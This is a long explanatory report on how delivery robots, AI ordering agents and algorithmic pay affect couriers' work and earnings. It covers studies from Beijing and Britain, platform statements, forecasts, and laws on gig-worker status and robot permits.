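Estimates of a new tool's effect on couriers often assume there are enough orders to fill the time it saves. In *ParkSense*, Hu and Li (2026) propose software that would use satellite and street images to find a legal parking spot near the right entrance. It would run on the computer of a car with self-driving hardware, mostly while the car waits at red lights. They estimate it could raise an American delivery driver's income by $3,000 to $8,000 a year.

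Hu and Li calculate that a driver who earns $20 an hour and saves 2.5 minutes on each of 30 deliveries a day saves 75 minutes, worth $25. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $6,000. They haven't tested the system on the road, and they say the estimate assumes drivers can use the saved time to make more deliveries.

If every courier in the hypothetical town used the software, they would save about 42 hours over the evening's 1,000 orders but need another 135 orders to fill that time. Without those extra orders, they would still share $9,000 and would wait longer. If only one courier used it, that courier would do better by getting back sooner and taking offers that would have gone to someone else. The $6,000 figure might therefore be right for that courier but not for couriers as a group.

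The estimate is also for an unusually busy driver. At the Gridwise average of about 1.6 deliveries an hour, 30 deliveries would take almost 19 hours. The typical American courier, who is active for about ten weeks a year and makes about 11 deliveries a week, would save time worth less than $100. Hu and Li think drivers could also avoid hundreds of dollars a year in parking fines, a benefit that doesn't depend on extra orders.

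### Assignments and deadlines in Beijing

In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers*, Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022) studied couriers on one of China's two largest delivery platforms. They analyzed records of 100,000 couriers who worked in Beijing between September and December 2021 and interviewed 15 couriers they met resting by the road between orders. The platform has "specialized" couriers, who work in a fixed area with daily minimums, and "crowdsourced" couriers, who work when they like.

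| | Specialized | Crowdsourced |
|---|---|---|
| Can refuse an order | No | Yes |
| Share of couriers | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Share of orders | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Median orders per working day | 25 to 30 | 5 to 10 |
| Median hours per working day | 5 to 5.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Median on-time rate | 90 to 100% | 50 to 60% |

Judging by their medians, the specialized couriers make about five deliveries an hour, three times the average American courier's pace. Short trips explain part of the difference, since the restaurants in the app are usually within about three kilometers. Batching probably explains much of the rest. One courier got eight or nine orders at once in busy periods, and sometimes 12.

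The couriers mostly thought the software grouped orders sensibly. It tended to give them orders that were close together or on the way to a distant customer. They could offer up to three unwanted orders a day to other couriers, who had three minutes to take them. Some logged off at busy times to avoid being sent more orders than they could deliver.

Several interviewees believed that punctual couriers get more orders. In the records, couriers with higher on-time rates did carry more orders a day, among both specialized and crowdsourced couriers. But skilled couriers who know the area would be faster and busier even if the software ignored punctuality, so the correlation doesn't show that the software gives punctual couriers more orders.

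Deadlines were usually about 30 minutes after the customer ordered. The software extended some to as much as an hour when a courier had seven or eight orders, and couriers said it added about half an hour in bad weather. One said she couldn't have delivered on time in the rain without the extra time.

All 15 couriers complained about slow restaurants. A courier can report a delay twice and gets six more minutes each time for that restaurant's order, but the deadlines don't change for other customers' orders waiting in the same box.

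A slow kitchen can therefore push couriers to ride fast. Suppose a restaurant takes 20 of the 30 minutes, the customer lives three kilometers away, and finding the door takes three minutes. The courier has seven minutes to ride there and must average about 26 kilometers an hour, including stops at traffic lights. One six-minute extension lowers the required average to about 14 kilometers an hour.

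Speeding saves much less time than that. Riding three kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour instead of 25 saves 72 seconds. Extending deadlines automatically when a restaurant is late would do far more to keep couriers on time and would remove a reason to run red lights. Chen and colleagues measured punctuality rather than accidents, so their study can't show how many accidents longer deadlines would prevent. A platform could find out by extending deadlines in some districts before others and comparing injuries.

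### Uber's changing pay in Britain

The most detailed evidence on pay-setting software comes from drivers, not couriers. Uber used to pay British drivers a fixed share of a fare based on time and distance. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records the drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law.

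| Average pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Per hour on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows differ because drivers spent more of their time waiting. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that utilization fell from about 60% to 53%. If utilization had stayed at 60%, drivers would have earned about £21.50 per available hour, so the extra waiting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in earnings per available hour.

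That makes it less clear that the new pricing was the cause. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, which would lengthen waits under any pay formula. Higher fares may also have reduced the number of passengers. Binns and colleagues say their study can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of changes in demand, traffic or the workforce.

The change in how Uber divides fares is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing. Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips the company took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips. The app doesn't show how Uber divides each fare, so a driver can get a poor share of a high one without knowing it.

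Experience also became less useful for a while. The researchers trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips failed completely in 2023. One trained on 2023 trips worked well in 2024, so pay still followed a pattern, but drivers had to learn a new one.

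Of the 258 drivers, 114 had records for both years, and 93 of those earned less per hour afterwards. The 258 are a small part of Uber's 100,000 drivers in the UK, and people who volunteer their data to a workers' organization may have had more problems than most. The study also adjusts pay using the Retail Prices Index, which rose faster than Britain's main measure of consumer prices in those years, so the real fall was probably somewhat smaller than 14%.

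Couriers could face the same problem. A platform can keep pay per active hour almost steady while couriers earn less per hour online, and records of completed deliveries alone wouldn't show the drop.

### AI that places the order

AI may also affect how much people order. At a conference in Turin in October 2026, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, predicted that the growing number of AI agents would increase demand for delivery networks and human labor (Constantin, 2026, *DoorDash’s Tony Xu*). He argued that agents are most useful for recurring tasks, many of which are physical, such as shopping, eating and returning things.

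So far, other companies' agents have brought couriers almost no work. Later that month, Xu said these agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total" on DoorDash (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). Five hundred orders would be about one for every two million that DoorDash completed in the third quarter alone. Uber counted 500 food deliveries and four rides booked by agents in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries.

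Agents could still become important. Two of the best-known, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, launched only in September, and some of the obstacles look temporary. For example, agents that rely on out-of-date menus show customers the wrong prices (Cross, 2026, *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*). In August, Xu blamed low use partly on AI companies' focus on business customers and coding (PYMNTS, 2026, *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not*).

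A more lasting obstacle is that ordering dinner is already easy. Uber's chief executive said the median Uber Eats order takes 90 seconds to place, so an agent can't save much time. An agent that orders a dinner the customer would have ordered anyway adds no work for couriers. Agents that compare fees across apps could make each platform's customers more sensitive to price, but moving an order from Uber Eats to DoorDash doesn't increase the total number of orders.

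The platforms' own assistants are doing better. With Ask DoorDash, a customer can type "filling dinner for a family of 4", narrow down the restaurants and have the app suggest an order, as DoorDash's *Stop Scrolling, Just Ask* describes. In early tests, grocery baskets were worth over 35% more than usual, and nearly half of restaurant orders came from places the customer hadn't tried before, Quartz reports. By October, baskets were worth nearly 50% more, according to Cross. Uber says baskets built with its Cart Assistance tool are about twice the average size.

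Larger baskets can mean fewer deliveries. Suppose a household spends $180 a month on six grocery orders of $30. If an AI assistant raises the average order to $45 and the household's budget stays the same, the household needs only four deliveries. Couriers would keep all six only if the household spent $270 a month. The assistant may not have caused the larger baskets, because someone who uploads a long shopping list was probably already planning a big order.

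Cross also reports that DoorDash cut the delay in its grocery reordering tool from 16 seconds to two, and that the tool's order rate rose by about 34%. This is closer to evidence of extra demand, but some of those customers might otherwise have found the same groceries by searching. DoorDash could measure the effect by giving its assistant to a random half of customers and comparing the total orders from each half over several months.

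Bigger grocery orders could still help couriers in other ways. When the courier also does the shopping, a longer list means more work per order. A week's groceries are too heavy for most delivery drones, though many such orders would be under the 30-pound limit of DoorDash's road robot, Dot.

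## Surveys of couriers, company statements and forecasts

Many couriers and drivers say in surveys that they worry about losing work to machines. The platforms mostly say that people will keep carrying most orders, but couriers could lose a lot of work even if that is true. Couriers' earnings also depend on how many other people want the job, and in China, laid-off workers and graduates are already turning to gig work.

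### What couriers expect

Everee's *Behind the Wheel* (2026) reports that 53% of 413 American drivers surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 were concerned that autonomous vehicles would reduce jobs. The sample mixes food couriers with taxi, ride-hailing and medical transport drivers, some of whom have more to fear from robotaxis than from delivery robots, so the figure for couriers alone could be quite different.

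Circuit, which sells route-planning software, found both more fear and more enthusiasm among delivery drivers. In its undated survey, 80% feared losing their jobs to AI, but 90% thought AI would ultimately benefit the industry, according to FreightWaves' *Consumers — and even drivers — ready for driverless, drone deliveries*. About half expected sidewalk robots to become normal within five years. Nearly 90% were interested in a career in driverless or drone delivery. However, saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to anything, and there will probably be far fewer of those jobs than couriers.

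Couriers' answers probably depend a lot on how the question is worded. PYMNTS's *Labor Economy Workers Less Worried Than Office Workers About Robots* reports that the American workers who could be most exposed to automation aren't acting as though humanoid robots are about to replace them on a large scale. A courier could doubt that humanoid robots will do so soon and still worry about six-wheeled robots taking short trips.

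None of these results shows what couriers would do if their orders fell. *Robots at your doorstep*, a study of how customers feel about automated parcel delivery, recommends more research on how delivery workers react. Mesa would be a good place to start, because couriers there already share orders with DoorDash's Dot robot. Researchers could ask them what other work they could get, then check a year later what they had done.

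### Who depends on the income

Most people who deliver or drive for a platform do it part-time, but the minority who work long hours do much of the work. Uber reports that 85% of its drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for less than 40 hours a week, so 15% use it for 40 or more. If those 15% averaged 50 hours, the 61% who work less than 20 hours averaged eight, and everyone else averaged 30, the 15% would supply 38% of all the hours and the 61% would supply 25%.

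Drivers can still depend on part-time income. In the Everee survey, 61% of drivers had borrowed money while waiting for their driving pay. Everee sells payroll services and has an interest in showing that drivers need their money quickly, but the figure suggests that many have little saved.

People also use platform work as a kind of insurance against lost earnings. A 2016 study of bank accounts by Farrell and Greig, cited in *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017), strongly suggests that people do more platform work when their earnings from other jobs fall. Someone who delivers twice a month, or not at all, may therefore depend on the work after losing a job.

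Automation would make this insurance less valuable even if anyone could still sign up. At $15 an hour, a courier needs about 27 hours online to cover a $400 bill. If machines took 20% of the orders and earnings fell to $12.64 an hour, as in the earlier example where everyone stayed online, it would take about 32 hours.

### What flexibility is worth

Chen and colleagues estimated how much Uber drivers gain from choosing their own hours, using hourly records of nearly 200,000 American drivers from September 2015 to April 2016. If a driver works in an hour expected to pay $15 but stays home in one expected to pay $25, the driver's time must have been worth more in the second hour. From many such choices, the researchers estimated each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay the driver would accept for a given hour.

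Suppose a courier can expect to earn $15 in any hour. She would work an hour on Tuesday evening for as little as $9, but on Wednesday her child is ill and she would need $25. If she can choose her hours, she works only on Tuesday and gains $6. She would turn down a job that required both hours, because it would pay $30 and she would need at least $34.

Chen and colleagues found that drivers gained more than twice as much from flexible work as they would have from less flexible work at the same pay. If their schedules were inflexible, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds.

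These drivers had all chosen flexible work, so they probably value flexibility more than most people. In an experiment the paper cites, most call-center applicants would give up little pay for flexibility, though a minority would give up much more. Uber supplied the data, one of the researchers worked there, and another was a former employee who held stock options. Uber could check how the paper presented confidential information but had no right to influence the findings.

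The timing of lost orders therefore matters to couriers as well as the number. In the earlier example of a neighborhood with 30 robots' worth of capacity, couriers lost 75% of afternoon orders but 30% of dinner orders. A parent who can work only during school hours can't replace the lost afternoon orders with dinner deliveries.

### How layoffs elsewhere can lower couriers' pay

More orders don't raise couriers' hourly earnings for long if enough new couriers join. Layoffs in other industries can push earnings below their level before orders rose, because people with worse alternatives will accept lower pay.

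In the hypothetical town, couriers carry 1,000 orders at $9 each in an evening and earn $15 an hour over 600 hours online. Suppose orders grow by 20% to 1,200, so couriers share $10,800. If people who have lost other jobs will deliver for $12 an hour, they keep joining until the total reaches 900 hours. Each hour online then pays 20% less than before, and utilization drops from 58% to 47%. AI that replaced office workers could therefore lower couriers' earnings even in a town with no delivery robots.

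### China's growing flexible workforce

A Chinese think tank expects the number of people in flexible employment, those without a permanent full-time contract, to rise from 280 million in 2025 to 320 million in 2026, Reuters reported in July. Analysts told Reuters that the construction industry had collapsed, manufacturers were automating and cutting costs, and weak demand and AI were hurting white-collar workers. One man began driving for a ride-hailing app after he lost his job as a software tester. He works from 7 a.m. until nearly midnight and earns about 6,000 yuan a month after paying to rent and charge the car.

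The evidence that people turn to gig work after losing a job is much clearer than the evidence that AI caused the job loss. Caixin's *How China's Growing Gig Economy Has Left a Generation Adrift* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 77% of ride-hailing drivers said they had started because they were unemployed. That figure covers drivers rather than delivery riders and doesn't separate AI from the property crisis or any other cause of unemployment.

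Estimates of the number of riders vary widely. Xinhua puts it at more than 10 million, *Unanticipated Shocks and Gig Labor Supply* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) at 13 million, and the think tank at 16 million. Chinascope's *Reports Highlight Oversupply of Delivery Riders and Ride-Hailing Drivers in China* cites industry estimates of nearly 20 million, compared with a need for only about 4 million experienced riders.

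That comparison exaggerates the surplus. According to Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor's *China's push for 'flexible work' masks surging unemployment*, the 4 million figure comes from the bank UBS, which estimated 110 million orders a day and assumed that each rider delivers 30 to 40. But the typical "crowdsourced" courier in the Beijing records made only 5 to 10 deliveries on a working day. If 16 million people shared 110 million orders, they would average about seven each, which looks more like a large part-time workforce than 12 million idle couriers. Still, many of these couriers could work longer hours if the pay were good enough, which would limit any rise in earnings.

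The labor group also describes a drop from 7.45 million Meituan couriers in 2023 to 3.36 million in 2024, but the first figure counts everyone who earned anything during the year, while the second is the average number active in a month. Riders come and go so quickly that the two figures could differ this much even if the workforce stayed the same size. Caixin's *China’s Gig Economy Boom Cools, Widening a Blue-Collar Divide* (2026) reports that an average of 22% of food-delivery riders left each month in 2025, down from 27.5% the year before.

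According to the think tank, riders' average hourly income rose 11% in 2025, to 37.3 yuan, but ride-hailing drivers' pay fell 1.8%. The number of riders grew by 6%, while Huanqiu's *中物联2026即时物流报告* (2026) reports that instant-delivery orders grew by at least 10%, to 60.35 billion.

But platforms were spending heavily to attract customers that year. Deep News' *Food Delivery Battle Enters Second Half* (2025) cites J.P. Morgan figures showing that food orders fell from a peak of 151 million a day in September to 145 million in October, mainly because of smaller subsidies and the season. If orders stay lower while more people look for gig work, riders' pay could fall in 2026.

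Some riders say their pay has already fallen. A cleaner in Beijing who delivers food until 10 p.m. told Reuters that he suspects the growing number of riders is pushing down pay per order, but that he has "no choice" but to continue. Chinascope describes riders in Shanghai whose monthly income fell from about 15,000 yuan to 12,000. Pay could fall in the largest cities while the national average rises, since instant delivery is growing much faster in smaller places.

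### What the platforms promise

The companies' statements about the future of this work use different measures, and each company has something to gain from what it says.

| | Statement | Measure | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, 2025 | Couriers will complete the "vast majority" of deliveries | Share of orders | Keep couriers signing up and win cities' approval for robots |
| Deliveroo, 2026 | The "majority" of orders will still involve riders | Share of orders | Win permission from more councils and the government |
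| Uber, 2026 | There could be "less work for many drivers over the long run" | Trips available to drivers | Persuade cities to favor networks that mix drivers and robotaxis |

Couriers' share of orders is a poor measure of how much work they have. If their share fell from all orders to 90%, the total would have to grow by 11% for them to carry as many as before. If it fell to 51%, still a majority, the total would have to almost double. Deliveroo's promise, in TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon*, also uses the vague word "involve", which could cover a rider who only loaded the robot.

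DoorDash says its Dot robot will fill gaps on local trips and help it keep up with growing demand, including late at night. The company hasn't published data showing how many of Dot's orders couriers would otherwise have carried.

Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, said the robots are "not about replacing" riders and that the real question is the best split between robots and riders (Young, 2026, *Deliveroo to roll out delivery robots in five UK locations*). He expects dense cities will always need people, yet Deliveroo chose Canary Wharf, a dense business district in London, for its first robots. Kuusi also said cheap robots would make delivery much more affordable. This would increase orders only if Deliveroo passed the saving on to customers.

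According to *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026), Coco's robots will take short, low-margin trips while riders concentrate on longer ones. A short trip may earn Deliveroo little because the rider's pay uses up most of the fee, so a low margin for the company doesn't mean low pay for the rider.

Uber is the most open of the companies about possible losses of work. It expects demand for transport to grow but says drivers in many cities will have fewer trips, or different ones. The warning also supports its argument that robotaxis should share an app with drivers. But DoorDash and Deliveroo run mixed fleets too, and neither has given couriers a similar warning.

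### The unions' replies

The GMB union, which represents Deliveroo's riders, called the British trials "disappointing" and complained that Deliveroo hadn't negotiated them with workers, according to TechRadar's *'Innovation should not come at the expense of real people'*. It also objected that the company was investing in robots in Nottingham but not in its riders there. The union called Uber's plans for London "premature" in its *Robotaxi plans for London 'must protect drivers'*.

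GMB's main demand is a say in how Deliveroo introduces the robots, and getting one would also make the union more useful to its members. GMB doesn't estimate how many orders riders will lose. Promising a minimum number of rider hours in each robot area would address the risk to riders' work much more directly than Deliveroo's promise about the majority of orders.

In Eco-Business' *Rise of delivery robots leaves drivers fearful of job losses*, the couriers' branch of another British union, the IWGB, also criticized companies for spending on robots instead of workers. Matthew Cole of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in the same article that companies want to get rid of their workers but still need them. Companies have needed couriers so far, but whether they continue to depends on how well the machines work.

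### Past forecasts

In 2016, the consulting firm McKinsey predicted that autonomous vehicles would deliver most parcels within about ten years. That hasn't happened, even in China, where delivery machines still work mainly in limited areas such as campuses. Machines carry less than 1% of DoorDash's orders, but most of those are meals, which McKinsey's forecast didn't cover.

DoorDash's history helps explain the delay. The company began working on robots in about 2017. Eight years later, its chief executive, Tony Xu, said it still had no formal commercial service with autonomous machines in the United States and described the effort as mostly "pain and suffering" (Mathews, 2025, *DoorDash CEO Tony Xu says path to autonomous deliveries*). A company has to build the vehicle, write the software and run a delivery network that can rescue a stuck robot, and Xu said few companies are good at all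 three.

But McKinsey's mistake is only weak evidence that today's forecasts are also too optimistic. Three weeks after Xu spoke, DoorDash unveiled its Dot robot. Within a year, the company was forecasting that Dot would carry a high-single-digit percentage of orders in its largest test market by the end of 2026. Unlike most statements about the future of couriers, that forecast includes a number and a date, so DoorDash could soon show whether it was right.

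### Current forecasts

The bank Barclays has made the most detailed recent forecast. According to Wallstreetcn's *Can't Beat AI?* (2026), Barclays thinks autonomous delivery could cut the cost of an order from $9 to $1 and, by 2035, add $16 billion to food platforms' profits and more than $80 billion to the value of their orders.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on couriers. With a price elasticity of 2, each dollar that platforms take off customers' bills brings in about $2 of extra orders, so $80 billion of extra orders would require $40 billion of price cuts. The platforms also keep $16 billion, so the total saving is $56 billion. At $8 saved per delivery, machines would have to carry 7 billion orders a year. The table compares this result with the one for an elasticity of 5.3, the highest Seattle estimate, and assumes an average order of $34.

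| | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts for customers | $40 billion | $15 billion |
| Extra profit for platforms | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Orders that machines carry | 7.0 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Extra orders | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Change in couriers' orders | −4.6 billion | −1.5 billion |

In both cases, couriers would carry fewer orders than they would have without the machines. For comparison, DoorDash now completes about 4 billion orders a year. The losses would be smaller if faster service led customers to order more, or if some of the profit came from commissions on the extra orders. At DoorDash's current revenue per order, those commissions and fees could bring in about $11 billion. Even if all of it were profit, at an elasticity of 5.3 couriers would carry only about as many orders as they would have without the machines.

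The assumed $1 cost would be hard to reach. At $15 an hour, a dollar pays for four minutes of human work, leaving nothing to cover the robot itself. Serve's direct costs are probably still more than $13 per food delivery. Platforms could get close to $1 only if restaurants and customers kept loading and unloading the robots for free and the robots rarely needed help.

Employment forecasts can disagree because they count different workers. AI Work Index's *delivery rider* gives a projection of 8% growth in the number of American delivery truck drivers and driver/sales workers between 2024 and 2034. That is less than 1% a year, and many of these people drive vans or trucks for an employer. JD.com's founder expects robots to make all deliveries eventually, but he gave no date, so his forecast cannot yet be disproved.

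## Laws on courier pay and status, and on delivery machines

A platform that can send either a courier or a machine has good reason to send the cheaper one, and laws affect the cost of both. Minimum pay and employment rights make couriers more expensive, while permits, speed limits and fees do the same for machines, and a ban rules machines out. Any protection that robot rules give couriers is usually a side effect, because most cities wrote them to protect pedestrians.

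### How rules change the cost of a delivery

The bank Barclays estimated in April 2026 that a machine delivery costs $5 to $7 where labor is expensive, $3 to $4 less than delivery by a rider (Yglesias 2026, *Will Robots Finally Make Food Delivery Cheap?*). Serve probably spends $13 or more on each food delivery, so the estimate may be closer to what platforms pay than to what robots cost to run. The table assumes a $7 machine delivery and a 20-minute, three-mile trip.

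| | Courier | Machine | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay floor | $5.20 | $7.00 | Courier, by $1.80 |
| New York's hourly rate | $8.89 | $7.00 | Machine, by $1.89 |
| Seattle's rate per minute and mile | $11.02 | $7.00 | Machine, by $4.02 |
| Seattle's rate, with a $1 levy on machine deliveries | $11.02 | $8.00 | Machine, by $3.02 |
| Seattle's rate, with a $20-an-hour attendant for each machine | $11.02 | $13.67 | Courier, by $2.65 |

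The New York figure assumes that couriers are busy for 83% of their paid time, as they were in late 2024, so a 20-minute trip accounts for about 24 minutes of paid time.

The design of a pay floor affects which trips a platform would automate. Seattle's formula requires $6.02 for a 12-minute, one-mile delivery, which is less than delivery by machine costs. The formula therefore gives platforms more reason to automate longer trips, which suit road robots and drones, than short ones, which suit sidewalk robots.

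Speed limits raise the cost of robot deliveries. In Coral Gables, Florida, a city commissioner wanted to limit sidewalk robots to 6 mph, Serve preferred 8, and the commissioner settled for 7, the Miami Herald reports. If a robot travels a mile each way and spends ten minutes in total on pickup and drop-off, the job takes 25 minutes at 8 mph, 27 at 7 mph and 30 at 6 mph. If the robot was always busy, each delivery would cost about a fifth more at 6 mph than at 8 mph.

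Couriers' employment status also affects how much a platform saves by using machines. A platform that pays per delivery saves a courier's fee on every order it gives to a machine. One that employs couriers by the hour must pay for the whole shift anyway, so it saves almost nothing until it schedules fewer shifts.

### Employee or self-employed

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to make it easier for people who work through apps to claim employee status. If a platform controls their work, the law presumes they are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and that the European Commission estimates companies wrongly treat one in five of them as self-employed.

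Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

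Couriers in the other countries mostly have to wait, because a directive doesn't generally bind private companies until countries write it into national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for adopting a law to protect whistleblowers late. Germany is late with this directive too. In the fall its upper house, the Bundesrat, was still asking the government for a draft bill, and suggested requiring food platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support this requirement because it would stop platforms from using subcontractors.

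The change could be expensive for platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, whose earnings after expenses were under €4 an hour, roughly one-third of France's minimum wage. A platform that had to pay such couriers the minimum wage for every hour would have a strong reason to cut their waiting time, as New York's platforms did, and a stronger reason to try robots.

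Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and the authorities now want about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

The US federal government, by contrast, has loosened its test of who is an employee. On November 19, 2026, the Department of Labor announced a rule that replaces its stricter 2024 test. Under the new rule, a worker's status depends on whether they are in business for themselves or depend economically on a company for work (U.S. Department of Labor, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act*, 2026). Randall (2026), in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, calls it a two-factor test. In the similar 2021 rule, the two main factors were control over the work and the opportunity for profit or loss. Couriers choose their hours and can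 decline offers, which suggests self-employment, but the platform sets their pay, which suggests they are employees.

The federal rule doesn't override state or local laws, so the pay floors in Seattle and New York still apply. California's Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, keeps app-based couriers self-employed but guarantees them 120% of the local minimum wage for active time, plus a payment per mile. Enforcement is a separate problem. New York City sent warning letters to more than 60 delivery companies in January 2026, and in July one app admitted it wasn't paying the minimum, according to headlines in Streetsblog USA's *Delivery workers*.

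Britain has a status between employee and self-employed, called "worker", which brings the minimum wage and paid holidays. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers. In 2023 it ruled against Deliveroo riders who wanted the company to recognize their union, largely because the riders could send someone else to do the job. Deliveroo can therefore add robots without first having to cut a workforce of employees.

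China also recognizes a middle group of workers, whom platforms manage but don't fully employ. Guidelines from 2021 call for these workers to have written agreements and earn at least the local minimum wage. Full employees, such as JD.com's full-time riders, get pension, medical, unemployment, maternity and work-injury insurance. Most other riders have only the injury scheme that China extended nationwide in July 2026, although Meituan has begun to repay half the pension contributions of riders who earn enough. Platforms pay into the injury scheme for orders carried by riders but not by robots, though the charge is too small to affect the choice between riders and robots much.

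### Rules for the software

The EU directive also covers algorithmic management. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Haász adds that platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Workers can contest other important decisions and ask for a person to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

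Simet and Bacciarelli describe two examples of conduct that such rules can cover. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for riders who missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

These rights could matter where couriers share orders with machines. When dispatch software assigns an order to a robot, a courier loses the chance to deliver it. Couriers' representatives could argue that the platform must explain how it divides orders between couriers and robots, and consult them before changing the method. No court appears to have tested this argument, and most countries don't yet have a law that would allow such a case.

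A new treaty takes a similar approach worldwide. On June 12, 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, adopted Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States voted against it and the UK abstained. Governments that ratify it must make sure platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the workers do the work and how they are paid. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, excluding tips, but governments only have to consider a minimum wage for the self-employed.

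Some of the treaty's protections, including collective bargaining and a safe workplace, apply to everyone, as the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026) explains. Workers can also request a written explanation and a review, with human involvement, when software suspends them or withholds their pay. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and negotiators ran out of time to finish the detailed guidance meant to accompany it. It also doesn't directly limit automation, and the right to an explanation and review doesn't cover couriers who simply get fewer offers because of a robot.

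### Permits, caps and bans

Cities differ widely in how they treat delivery machines.

| Place | Rule | Status | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Permits, with speed and weight limits | Three companies had permits in July 2026 | Another delivery option and fewer trips by larger vehicles |
| San Francisco, sidewalk robots | Testing only; nine robots in the whole city | In force since 2017 | Keep sidewalks clear for older people, children and disabled people |
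| San Francisco, drone testing | Special permit to test outdoors | Passed in December 2025, for 18 months | Keep industrial space for blue-collar jobs |
| Chicago | Pilot program | Ends in May 2027 unless the council extends it | Evaluate the robots |
| Toronto | Ban on sidewalks and bike lanes | Passed in December 2021, until a provincial pilot begins | Accessibility |
| Glendale, California | Moratorium | Passed 3–2 | Find out who runs the robots and how they affect the city |

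Washington, D.C., is among the cities more welcoming to delivery robots. Its transport department (DDOT) says in *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* that robots can replace trips by larger vehicles. Robots may weigh up to 275 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 10 mph. Companies must test how the robots behave around pedestrians with disabilities, and must report injuries and property damage to DDOT. Coco started with about 25 robots in the Logan Circle neighborhood, according to Axios' *Restaurant delivery robots return to D.C. with AI upgrade* (2026). At Serve's estimated rate of three to six deliveries per robot per day, Coco's robots would carry about 75 to 150 orders a day.

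Yglesias points out that the permits don't cover the people who steer the robots. Coco's robots in Washington are labeled "Human Operated," and the company employs trained pilots to drive them remotely. In 2019, Kiwibot drew criticism for paying people in Colombia about $2 an hour to drive its robots in Berkeley, California. Twenty minutes of a pilot's time costs 67 cents at that wage and $6.67 at $20 an hour. A rule that only requires a human operator could therefore preserve work without keeping it in the city where couriers lose jobs.

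San Francisco requires an operator near each delivery robot. A city supervisor first proposed banning the robots because they might obstruct older people, children and people with disabilities, Fortune (2017) reported. The city instead allowed testing, and the San Francisco Public Works Code prohibits any other use. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* lists a limit of three robots per company and nine in total, and its *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) repeats the three-robot limit. Smart Cities Dive reported that robots are limited to 3 mph and to areas with few pedestrians, with an operator within 30 feet. A commercial service would make little sense with an attendant for every robot, even if the city removed the cap.

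Toronto's council voted to ban pavement robots after its accessibility committee raised safety concerns (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). Glendale paused delivery robots because officials wanted to learn how they affected residents and restaurants (Restaurant Business, *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*). Nearby Culver City went ahead with a one-year pilot in August 2026 (Culver City Crossroads, 2026, *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots*). In Virginia, state law gives the robots the same rights and duties as pedestrians, and operators need at least $100,000 of liability insurance (Arlington County, *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*).

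Chicago's pilot, which the city council approved in 2022, may be the next to change (Chicago Mayor's Office, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, 2022). When Coco and Serve tried to expand across the 1st Ward in early 2026, its alderman refused because 83.7% of residents who answered a survey strongly disagreed with the plan (WBEZ, 2026). People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, but complaints about blocked sidewalks continued in September (CBS News, *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*, 2026).

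A Chicago petition is one of the few efforts to address jobs as well as safety. It asks the city to publish its findings on safety and disability access and to hold a public hearing that covers effects on local jobs, according to CBS News. By June 2026 it had about 4,400 signatures, the Israeli news site ynet reported.

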